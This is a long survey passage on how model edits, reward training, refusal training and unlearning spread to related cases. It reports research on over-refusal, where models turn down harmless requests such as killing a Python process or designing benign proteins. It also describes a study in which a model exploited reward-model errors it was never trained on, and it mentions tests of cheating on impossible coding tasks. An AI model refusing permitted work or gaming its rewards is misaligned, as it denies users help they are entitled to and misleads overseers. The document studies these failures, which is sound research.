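Researchers distinguish ripples within one entity, such as a change to Messi's birthplace, from ripples in hidden space, which reach a different subject because the model represents it similarly. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* that the first kind is a special case of the second. They edited GPT2-XL and measured how its perplexity changed on about 30,000 facts from a knowledge graph. Perplexity is higher when the model assigns a text lower probability. In such a graph, facts that share an entity are neighbours, and the distance between two facts is the number of links between them.

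The tests showed no consistent relation between a fact's graph distance from the edit and the damage to it. In one test with a single ROME edit, perplexity fell by 2.2 for facts one link away and rose by 4.7 for facts with no connection to the edit. Similarity between the model's own embeddings better predicted which facts were affected, though it didn't account for the whole pattern.

The paper also reports that the best existing method severely affected 16.51% of unrelated facts. That figure must depend heavily on what counts as severe. Elsewhere, the paper counts a fact as significantly affected if its perplexity rises by more than the average change plus two standard deviations, and only a few facts meet that test after one edit.

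Ripple effects in a model's hidden space complicate research on preferences, because researchers usually choose control concepts by meaning. A control concept that seems unrelated to cycling may still be close to it in the hidden space. If so, its rating will change for the same reason as the ratings of related concepts, and subtracting that change as drift will remove real spillover.

### Scoring two facts for entanglement

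A developer would like to know before an edit which facts it will disturb. GradSim, which Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, introduced, compares the gradients of two facts. The gradient of a fact lists how much a small change to each weight would raise or lower the probability of its answer. For facts x and y, with questions q and answers a,

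GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

A high GradSim score means that a weight change that makes one answer more likely tends to make the other more likely too. Qin and colleagues tested the score on GPT2-XL and Llama-2-7B with ROME and MEMIT. Its correlation with how well an edit spread to related facts reached 0.85. However, they found no significant correlation for facts that should stay the same, so GradSim did not predict unwanted changes in their tests.

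Shared gradients can spread an edit to statements that do not logically follow from it. After models were edited to say that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria, they also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients of the statement and its negation were very similar. The models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked which language he speaks.

CLaRE, the method that Baser and colleagues propose, needs no gradients. It runs the model on each fact as far as the last important layer, records the internal representation h at the final token of the subject, and compares the two:

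CLaRE(i, j) = cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)

For Llama 3 8B, the recorded vector takes up about 16 kilobytes, compared with 32 gigabytes for a full gradient. The researchers tested both scores on three models and five editing methods, using 1,000 pairs of facts per model. CLaRE scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.92 with the size of the change, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim scores.

CLaRE's lead is probably real but may be smaller than it looks. The researchers picked pairs that covered a wide range of changes, which tends to produce higher correlations than random pairs. For Llama 3, the correlations with one measure of change are 0.80 to 0.88 in the main results, but only 0.62 to 0.71 in the same paper's comparison of layers, which seems to use the same measure. The comparison with GradSim also didn't suit that method, because Qin and colleagues had tested whether the right new answer spreads,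 while Baser and colleagues measured the size of any change, right or wrong.

Facts with a CLaRE score below about 0.7 hardly changed, and above that the changes grew quickly. But a high score indicates only a risk of change. When the researchers changed the capital of Denmark to London in GPT2-XL, the fact about Sweden's capital had a score of 0.88, yet the log-probability of "Stockholm" moved by just 0.07. They give several examples of high scores with little effect, though one is a shift of 2.12, which would be about an eightfold change in probability if they used natural logarithms.

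Because each fact required so little storage, the researchers could compare all 11,427 facts in their collection. In GPT-J, the fact about Kate Winslet's citizenship scored above 0.7 when compared with 1,257 other facts. One cluster contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 88% of its links joined facts about different subjects. A test limited to questions about the edited person would miss nearly all of these facts.

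### One biased sentence

The same tools can edit a stereotype. In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (2024), Chen, Huang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Poor performer in math is female". They then described a girl and a boy who were new to a math class and asked the model for the gender of the poor performer. Across the gender edits, ROME raised Llama 3 8B's rate of stereotyped answers from 44% to 92%. Across the race edits, the rate rose from 15% to 100%.

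The researchers used BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, to test whether the bias spread. For example, a man and a woman are late for a meeting, and the model has to say which of them is the secretary. The researchers counted "unknown" as unbiased and any other answer as biased. After ROME inserted a single sentence about gender, Llama 3's bias score rose for gender and also for race, religion and sexual orientation. Fine-tuning on one sentence also raised bias across categories. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, so the edits had not simply broken the model.

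Putting the sentence in the prompt raised general bias much less. Part of that difference may come from the prompt being a weaker edit, since it also had less effect on the direct questions, raising stereotyped answers to only 64% for gender and 63% for race.

The spread from gender to race may only mean that the model learned to stop answering "unknown", since each edit replaced that answer with a named group. This would raise its bias score in every category even if its guesses did not follow the stereotypes. Terry's sports models may have changed in a similar way when they learned to name a favourite. The researchers compared the bias scores only with those of the unedited model. A better control would be an edit that replaces "unknown" with a definite answer about something harmless, such as who owns an umbrella. If that edit raised the bias score just as much, the stereotype would not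 be the cause.

### Edited morals

In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) edit either what a model does in a given scenario or how it judges a given action. Their benchmark draws on ten sets of questions, from everyday manners to hard dilemmas. They report that edits can push a model towards kind or harmful choices in the edited scenario, and that the shift can extend to its moral choices in general. Some areas of morality shifted more than others.

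The paper treats this reach as something people could use well or badly. But its formal definition of the task requires the edited model to give the same output as before on every input outside the edit, so a broad shift counts as a failure even if it makes the model kinder.

Accuracy on moral questions, the measure of the broad shift, falls if a model adopts bad values, but also if it merely becomes confused. The size of the fall would help to tell these apart. If half of the correct answers are "yes", a confused model should score about 50%, and a model with inverted values should score well below that.

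*CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) is a benchmark of more than 1,200 edits to moral judgments. One edit changes what confessing to a mistake demonstrates from "accountability" to "self-incrimination". Another changes cheating on an exam from an example of dishonesty to an example of creativity. Each edit comes with reworded versions and with neighbouring prompts whose answers should stay the same. The researchers ran most of their tests on GPT2-XL, which is too small and old to provide much evidence about the moral judgments of current models. The benchmark's design is more useful here because it treats a moral judgment as if it were a fact.

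### Which ripples are correct?

Cohen and colleagues could write rules for how an edit to one fact should change others because facts constrain one another. If an edit gives someone a different mother, the new mother's other children become that person's siblings. Some links between facts are weaker. Messi's team determines his league but only makes it likely that he lives in a particular country. Cohen and colleagues concede that for more distant facts, it is unclear how to decide automatically what should change.

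A new fact also usually rules out the old one, since Messi can't play for both clubs, but many of the moral edits are compatible with the answers they replace. A confession can show accountability and also be self-incriminating. Another edit in *CounterMoral* replaces biodiversity with tourism as what wildlife conservation protects, although it can protect both. In these cases, nothing else has to change to keep the model's answers consistent.

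A few rules do apply to preferences. A model that likes bicycles should like bikes. If it prefers cycling to taking the train and taking the train to driving, it should prefer cycling to driving. A general value also covers its instances, so a model that values honesty should disapprove of a particular lie unless something more important is at stake.

These rules don't cover most related concepts, so the ripple rates depend on what the developer wanted. Suppose that after an edit in favour of cycling, a model also rates walking, trains and motorcycles more highly, but not home insulation. A developer who wanted to promote low emissions would want the ratings of walking, trains and insulation to change, but not that of motorcycles, so the positive ripple rate is two out of three and the negative rate is one out of one. A developer who wanted to change only cycling would want all four other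 ratings to stay the same, so the negative rate is three out of four and there is no positive rate.

GradSim and CLaRE can't settle this because they estimate how closely two items are linked without separating wanted changes from unwanted ones. They could still help choose which concepts to put on the lists. But their tests so far used facts with a named subject, and a value such as honesty has no single word where CLaRE could take its measurement.

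## Do reward models pass a preference on to related cases?

Developers usually teach a value such as honesty by scoring whole answers, often with a reward model. The reward model must score far more answers than its training data contained. Reward models extend what they learned to new cases, but they are less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of conversation and sometimes reward features nobody meant to reward.

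Spillover can arise in the reward model or in the language model trained on its scores. After training on pairs of answers that favour cycling, a reward model may also give higher scores to answers that recommend walking. A language model that gets high scores for recommending bicycles in travel chats may start to mention them in recipes, where no reward applied. Either can happen without the other. For example, a reward model could give high scores only to answers that recommend bicycles, and the language model could still learn to mention bicycles in every conversation.

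### Learning from pairs

An annotator reads a prompt with two answers, A and B, and marks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a number, r(A) or r(B), and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the two numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

For example:

- If r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 0.5, then P = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)) = 0.82.
- If r(A) = 3 and r(B) = 0, then P = 1 / (1 + e^(−3)) = 0.95.

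If the annotator chose A, training changes the weights to reduce −ln P, which widens the gap between the two scores. This push is proportional to 1 − P, so the first pair above (1 − P = 0.18) has more influence than the second (0.05). P depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to both scores leaves it unchanged. A researcher looking for spillover in the scores therefore has to compare answers to the same prompt.

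In the usual design, called an explicit reward model, the network turns the prompt and answer into a vector h, and a final layer turns h into the score. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, work out how one training step on a pair changes the score of some other answer. If only the final layer changes, and η is the learning rate, then

change in r(new) = η × (1 − P) × h_new · (h_A − h_B)

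The new answer's score rises if its vector overlaps more with the chosen answer's vector than with the rejected answer's. This resembles how an edit spreads to subjects whose keys overlap with the edited key, except that the rejected answer matters as much as the chosen one. Suppose the network represents walking as closer to cycling than to driving. Training on pairs that favour cycling over driving should then raise the score for walking, while training on pairs that favour cycling over walking should lower it, even though a developer could describe both datasets as "pro-cycling".

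### Which feature earned the preference?

A preference label does not record why the annotator preferred one answer to another. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give an example from robotics. A developer wants a robot arm to pick up a box large enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the annotator always prefers the large red one. The reward model can fit this data perfectly by scoring colour and ignoring size.

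To put numbers on this, suppose that the score is a for a large box plus b for a red one. The training pairs only constrain the sum a + b, so the three models in this table fit them equally well:

| Weight on size (a) | Weight on red (b) | P(large red preferred to small blue) | P(large blue preferred to small red) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

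The cream cheese chats had the same ambiguity. To address this kind of ambiguity, Hwang and colleagues ask the annotator for a short reason, such as "because it picks up the large box", and train the reward model to base its preference on the part of its representation that matches the reason. They report that this made reward models up to 1.5 times as accurate when the misleading correlations changed.

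Collecting more preference pairs from the same source does not stop a model from learning to rely on an irrelevant feature. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, describe two ways this reliance arises in preference training. The feature may be more common in the preferred answers, or it may tend to accompany a feature that the annotators do care about. Both patterns come from the source of the data, so a larger sample from that source has them too.

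Moya and colleagues recommend adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the irrelevant feature, with the winner picked at random. For the robot, a tie would pair a large red box with a large blue one. Training on such ties pushes b towards zero. A tie has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally, so they select the ties with the largest score gaps and need fewer than if they chose ties at random. However, the developer has to know which feature to vary.

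A reward model inherits some of its preferences from the pretrained model it is built on, rather than learning them from the preference pairs. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) scored every token in the vocabulary as a possible response and found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and those built on Gemma. The underlying models already differed in the same way. The differences also appeared when the researchers trained their own reward models on different base models while controlling for the source and amount of data. An unexpected preference may therefore come from the base model rather than from spillover. Training a second reward model on the same pairs, but from a different base, would help to check.

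### Meaning or wording?

Developers can also do without a separate reward model. Any language model that has had further training defines an implicit reward,

r(y) = β × ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives to answer y, π_ref(y) is the probability before training, and β is a constant. An answer has a high implicit reward if training made it more likely. DPO, the method behind the brand and sauce preferences that Parikh studied, trains this quantity directly on pairs, with the same Bradley-Terry formula.

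Razin and colleagues found that explicit and implicit reward models generalize very differently. For prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement, they wrote four answers that agree and four that disagree, and trained both kinds of reward model to prefer agreement. Both reached perfect accuracy on these answers. When they reworded the answers without changing their meaning, the explicit models still scored 100%, while the implicit models scored about 2%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the implicit models had learned to prefer the reworded answers that disagreed.

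This is probably because an implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so if training makes "Yes" more likely, it must make other openings less likely overall. The most likely of those may be words with the same meaning, such as "Certainly". Razin and colleagues' equation for the implicit model includes this effect, so training on a chosen answer can lower the reward of another answer with a similar representation if the two share few tokens.

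They also found evidence against a more obvious explanation, that an implicit model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. They trained models to recognize routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit model picked the correct route 99% of the time but could not produce a single correct one.

With ordinary training data, the gap was smaller and sometimes reversed. The table shows the average accuracy of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

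| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat pairs, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New mathematics pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models were clearly better at mathematics and code after training on chat, and the researchers leave the reason open. The last row shows almost no spread of either kind. A nearly perfect preference for correct mathematics gave the models no useful preference between chat answers or pieces of code.

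### From one dataset to another

"Helpful" should mean roughly the same thing in two collections of helpfulness data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one collection and tested them on others. Their main subject is weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels the pairs for a larger one, as a stand-in for people who supervise systems more capable than themselves. They also trained the larger models on the original labels, which gives a cleaner test of how a preference carries over. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on three helpfulness datasets:

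| Trained on | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

Every model did better than chance on every dataset, so some of the preference carried over. On Anthropic Helpful, the HelpSteer3 model beat chance by 11 points, about half the 22.6-point margin of the model trained on that dataset. On UltraFeedback, its margin over chance was 86% as large as that of the model trained on UltraFeedback.

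Across two model families and six datasets, models trained on a different dataset scored an average of 5.22 points below models trained on the test dataset. The gap was about 8.4 points on the helpfulness datasets, which implies a gap of only about 2 points on the harmlessness datasets. Perhaps the harmlessness gap is smaller because annotators agree more about what is harmful than about what is helpful, though the study didn't test this. Weak labels mattered less than the change of dataset. They added 1.15 points to the gap with the simplest training method and 0.23 with a method that keeps the model's internal representations close to their pretrained state.

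A reward model may score lower on another dataset because the datasets differ, even if it generalized well. The average preferred answer in HelpSteer3 is 389 tokens long, compared with 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Several annotators graded the answers in HelpSteer3, while GPT-4 rated those in UltraFeedback. If two groups of annotators want different things, a reward model that has learned the first group's preference perfectly will still mispredict some of the second group's choices. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets differ in too many ways to identify one cause.

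### When the prompt asks for something else

Sometimes a preference should not carry over to a related case. A reward model that has learned to favour thorough, formal answers should stop favouring them when the user asks for a short, casual one. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this with 1,097 questions. Each question has four answers in different styles, and each answer is the best choice for one version of the prompt. For a question about the meaning of "armed robbery", one version asks for a precise legal definition and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop.

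A reward model with a fixed preference would rank the four answers in the same order whatever the prompt. Each answer is the right choice for one version of the prompt, so this model would get exactly half of the pairs right and pick the best of four answers 25% of the time. The best of the 24 reward models that Zhou and Li tested scored 69.97% on pairs, and the best score for picking one of four was 49.27%. Current reward models therefore adjust to the prompt, but only partly. Two reward models with the same Llama base fit the earlier pattern, as the explicit one scored 62.7% on pairs and the implicit one, trained with DPO, scored 55.4%.

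The benchmark doesn't measure spillover directly, because Zhou and Li did not train a preference and then test whether it spread to related cases. Language models wrote both the prompts and the answers, and some errors may come from prompts that don't single out one answer.

### The goblins

The best-known case of a reward spreading unintentionally is in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the release of GPT-5.1 that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen ChatGPT mention goblins a few times asked for the word to be included in the check. The company found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increase did not seem urgent at the time.

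Mentions of the creatures increased with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI noticed that most came from conversations using "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. OpenAI had instructed the model to act in this personality as a playful mentor who acknowledges the strangeness of the world. Nerdy conversations produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so these mentions were nearly 80 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

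The instructions explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training had amplified it. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature answers higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. If mentioning creatures had made no difference to the score, the figure should have been around half. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the advantage, or say whether the reward came from a model trained on pairs. Either way, a reward meant for playfulness also partly rewarded mentions of goblins, much as a reward for large boxes can end up rewarding red ones.

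The goblins also appeared without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with it. OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt, and both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The absolute increases could still be very different: in an invented example, both rates would triple if mentions rose from 2% to 6% of answers with the prompt and from 0.03% to 0.09% without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. That is the most natural reading, but some other part of the training could have raised both rates, and the company does not report a comparison run without the Nerdy reward.

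Training on the model's own writing then made the problem worse. Answers that mentioned creatures earned high rewards, so the model produced more of them. Some of those answers went into the data for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model learned to imitate them. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It never offered the Nerdy personality with that model, yet GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

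The search also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become verbal tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI writes that it had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures, so raccoons may have been rewarded directly. The pattern could also be a generalization gradient, with the model's preference for goblins spreading to trolls and ogres and, more weakly, to pigeons. The published audit covers only "goblin" and "gremlin", and running the same comparison on "raccoon" would help to distinguish these explanations. If the Nerdy reward did not favor "raccoon" and the word still became more common, the habit must have spread from other words or come from another part of the training.

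OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company added an instruction to Codex as a stopgap. The instruction, which Willison (2026) reproduces, bans goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. An instruction like this hides the preference without removing it, and OpenAI published a command that lets users delete the instruction and see the goblins again. Labelling answers with and without a goblin as ties might have prevented the problem.

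### Biases that the training never rewarded

In a controlled experiment reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues first trained a model on synthetic documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors but not others. The model also exploited the errors it had not been trained to exploit.

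Similarity between the quirks is a poor explanation for this result, because the documents linked them only by describing them all as behaviors that reward models score highly. The model seems to have learned to do whatever earns a high score, and then used what it had read about which behaviors earn one. It had already read about the held-out errors, so the experiment doesn't imply that a model rewarded for goblins would come to favor trolls without having read that they are rewarded too.

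### Good behaviour learned in health chats

Developers want the effects of some rewards to spread to related cases. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement-learning data with conversations about health, and rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution about risks. Each conversation had written criteria for scoring the model, such as whether it clearly retracts a claim about Crohn's disease that it can't verify. They also trained a comparison model on ordinary data alone, with the same amount of computing power.

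The health-trained model scored higher on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, and 14 of the gains were statistically significant. It scored significantly lower on one. The average gain was 11.3 points. On a test of whether models cheat when a coding task is impossible, the score rose from 0.136 to 0.400 (higher means less cheating). On a test of deception in the model's written reasoning, the score rose from 0.595 to 0.663. Many of these tests measure honesty or something close to it, so the result mostly shows a value spreading to new situations and is weaker evidence that one value spreads to another.

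The researchers tested whether practising on difficult ethical conversations is enough to improve a model, whatever the reward. They trained two models on a broader set of conversations, which covered health and other fields, and rewarded one for the good traits and the other for general helpfulness. On ten evaluations, the first model improved significantly on seven and the second on none. Both had practised on the same conversations, so the difference came from what the reward favoured.

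## What happens to harmless topics when a model learns to refuse or forget a related one?

Refusal training and unlearning can both affect harmless topics near their targets, even though developers intend them to be narrow. Refusal training teaches a model to turn down dangerous requests, and unlearning tries to remove one body of knowledge. Current models rarely refuse simple harmless questions that contain an alarming word, but they still refuse many harmless requests that more closely resemble dangerous ones. The evidence on unlearning is more limited, especially for language models.

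### Killing a Python process

In programming, to kill a process means to stop a running program. A model that has learned to refuse questions about killing people may also refuse to explain how to kill a process in Python. Researchers call this over-refusal.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models refuse harmless questions. It contains 250 safe questions, 25 of each of ten types. Some use a dangerous-sounding word in a harmless sense, as the Python question does. Others put something dangerous in a safe setting, such as building a weapon in the video game Minecraft. The researchers also slightly edited the safe questions to make 200 unsafe ones, for example about killing a person, because a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

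| Model (2023) | Safe questions: full refusal | Safe questions: partial refusal | Unsafe questions: full refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original instructions | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no instructions | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety instructions | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no instructions | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |

Removing the instructions that the developer puts before every conversation cut Llama 2's full refusals by more than half, so training was not the only cause. Röttger and colleagues attribute most of the refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models reacted to words such as "kill" regardless of the rest of the sentence.

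### Has the problem shrunk?

In August 2026, Jordan's *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* tested six models on the XSTest questions and several newer sets of harmless prompts. Two of the newer sets, OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject, contain prompts that look more like dangerous requests than XSTest's do.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
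| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

These models have almost stopped refusing the harmless questions in XSTest. Part of the improvement may come from developers training on similar questions, because the test has been public since 2023. Refusal rates on the harder sets don't show how often models refuse users in practice, because researchers designed those prompts to provoke refusals.

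The table counts only refusals the model itself wrote. A separate filter run by Anthropic blocked another 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts sent to Opus 5 and 13.0% of the FalseReject prompts. A filter's mistakes aren't spillover in the model, although the user gets no answer either way.

A newer version of a model can refuse more harmless requests than an older one. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on protein-design requests in sets of three. Each set applies the same task to a harmless human protein, then to one from a dangerous pathogen, and then to a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. On the harmless proteins, refusal rates ranged from 0% for several models to 91.5% for Kimi K2.6. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 32.9% of these requests, and the newer Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%.

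Both Claude models refused every request in the most dangerous group. Because the older model already scored 100%, this test couldn't have shown any gain from the extra refusals. The researchers think the Claude results describe Anthropic's whole service, including any filters, and not only the model.

### Words, meaning or topic?

Whether a model refuses a harmless prompt can depend on its wording as well as its meaning. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless prompts that a model refused and replaced one word with a synonym that has no association with harm. Across eight open models, this lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points. Replacing an unimportant word instead changed the rate by at most 2 points.

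The researchers also added an unrelated sexual or violent term to the end of harmless prompts. On Qwen3.5-4B, this raised refusals by 37 points compared with adding a neutral word. This result is harder to interpret than the synonym test. In nearly all the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so it may have been responding to what the prompt now seemed to mean.

Wording also affects refusals in real work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined requests from a sanctioned competition in defending computer networks and found that models refused 30.5% of requests containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them.

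These tests used finished models, so they don't show how the words acquired their effect. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested this by fine-tuning four pretrained models on 256 harmful questions, with answers that explained the danger but contained no stock refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". They then made five versions of the data, each adding a stock refusal only to answers whose question contained one particular word: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot". That changed about 51 answers in each version.

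Averaged over the models and words, the rate of helpful answers to harmless questions fell by 17 points when the questions contained the chosen word and by 6 points when they contained one of the other four words. So most of the drop was specific to the chosen word, and some of it looks like general drift. But in Llama 3.1 8B, helpful answers to harmless questions about money fell by at least 18 points whichever word the researchers chose, perhaps because the model already answered those questions least often. Each word had only 50 test questions, so a change of 6 points is three questions.

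In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) instead varied how closely harmless requests resembled harmful ones. They removed the harmful part from requests in a refusal-training dataset. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. They then rewrote each harmless version three times, moving further from the original each time. By the third rewrite, the filing cabinet was gone and the request was a general question about obtaining office documents. The table shows how often a Llama 3 model refused these harmless requests.

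| Harmless request | Before refusal training | After refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful part removed | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| Slightly reworded | 3.2% | 70.6% |
| Some details dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% |
| Only the general subject left | 2.0% | 45.4% |

This resembles a generalization gradient, but the more distant versions share both fewer words and less meaning with the training data. Drift was also large. In a related experiment, refusal training made the same model refuse 96% of school mathematics problems and 99% of requests for database queries, although the training data included about 22,000 ordinary harmless examples.

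When Xue and colleagues replaced those examples with 248 harmless requests modelled on the harmful ones, refusals fell to 1% for mathematics and 5% for database queries. The model still refused 59% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts, compared with 17% before any refusal training. These refusals are better evidence of spread to closely related topics, because the drift had mostly disappeared.

Whether a model refuses seems to depend less on the topic than on what the user asks it to do. Jordan took 265 requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, that a model sometimes refused, and rewrote each as a request for an explanation of the same topic. The refusals stopped in 263 cases. About 29 would have stopped by chance, because the models had not always refused the original requests. The rewriting also changed some of the wording, but models with a strong aversion to the topics would have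 refused many more of the rewritten requests.

Refusals of protein requests also depended on the task. For harmless human proteins, the four Claude models refused 10% of requests to predict a structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. But the target still mattered when the task stayed the same. Across all 19 models, the models refused 20% of requests involving harmless proteins and 42% of those involving proteins in the most dangerous group.

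### Forgetting one author

A company might use unlearning to remove private information, a copyrighted book or knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The cleanest method is to retrain the model from scratch without that data, but this is usually too expensive. A common shortcut, gradient ascent, reverses the training signal to make the model less likely to produce the text it should forget. Unlike an edit to a single fact, it doesn't supply a new answer.

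The TOFU benchmark uses 200 invented authors, so a model can't have learned about them in pretraining. Researchers fine-tune a model on questions and answers about all 200, then make it forget some of them. They test whether it can still answer questions about the other invented authors, real authors and general facts about the world, which are progressively further from the forgotten material.

*RWKU* (2024) tests forgetting on 200 famous people whom models can already answer questions about. If the person to be forgotten (the target) were a novelist, a target question might ask where she was born, and a "neighbour" question might ask who directed the film of her best-known book. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) explains that neighbour questions concern the target's works or associates, and that the model should still be able to answer them. The benchmark has 13,131 target questions and 11,379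 neighbour questions. It scores each answer by how much of the correct text it contains, so a good result is a low score on the target questions and a high score on the neighbour questions.

In *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), more than half of the target questions are designed to get around the unlearning, through methods such as synonyms, role play, reversed questions and other languages. If a model fails only when a question uses the original wording, it has learned to avoid that wording but still has the knowledge.

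A neighbour score is an average, so it doesn't show whether the most closely related facts are damaged most. The most direct evidence comes from image classifiers, which may behave differently from language models. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) deleted the digit 9 from a model that reads handwritten digits, and found the damage concentrated among images that the model represented as similar to the deleted ones.

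The proposed cause is that the shortcuts teach the model to label the forgotten examples differently than it would if it had never seen them. A model that had never seen a 9 would probably read one as a similar digit, such as a 4. One shortcut instead gives the 9s random labels, which might teach the model that a shape like a 9 is a 1. Some 4s have nearly the same shape, so the model may start to misread them too.

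In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Kumaran, Unni and colleagues (2026) argue that unlearning damages performance on similar examples because many methods change the weights that matter most for the forgotten examples without checking whether similar examples depend on the same weights. To measure the damage, they built a test set from the retained images whose internal representations were most similar to those of the forgotten ones. Sorting RWKU's neighbour questions by similarity to the target could likewise show how the damage varies with similarity.

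Exact deletion can instead remove too little. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) removed an image from the training data and retrained the model from scratch, but information about similar images was still recoverable. If those images show what the developer wanted to remove, the deletion has failed even though it followed the request exactly.

### Where to draw the boundary

Refusal training and unlearning therefore share a trade-off. A tight boundary around the target misses paraphrases of it, and a loose one takes in harmless relatives. Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse requests for help with burglary. The harmless relatives are questions from people such as locksmiths, tenants who have lost their keys and crime writers. These counts are invented:

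| Boundary | Burglary requests refused (of 100) | Harmless relatives refused (of 100) | Unrelated requests refused (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 70 | 5 | 0 |
| Medium | 90 | 25 | 0 |
| Loose | 99 | 60 | 2 |

Out of every 100 requests of each kind, the loose boundary stops 9 more burglary requests than the medium one and refuses 35 more harmless related requests. Whether that trade is acceptable depends on how common each kind of request is. If the harmless requests are 50 times as common, every 100 burglary requests come with 5,000 harmless ones, and the loose boundary refuses 1,750 more of those than the medium one. That is about 194 needless refusals for each extra burglary request stopped, compared with 50 when moving from the tight boundary to the medium one.

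For unlearning, the first column would count questions about the target that the model can no longer answer, and the second would count neighbouring facts it has lost. Lost facts are harder to work around than refusals, because a locksmith can rephrase a refused question, but rephrasing won't recover a fact the model has really forgotten.

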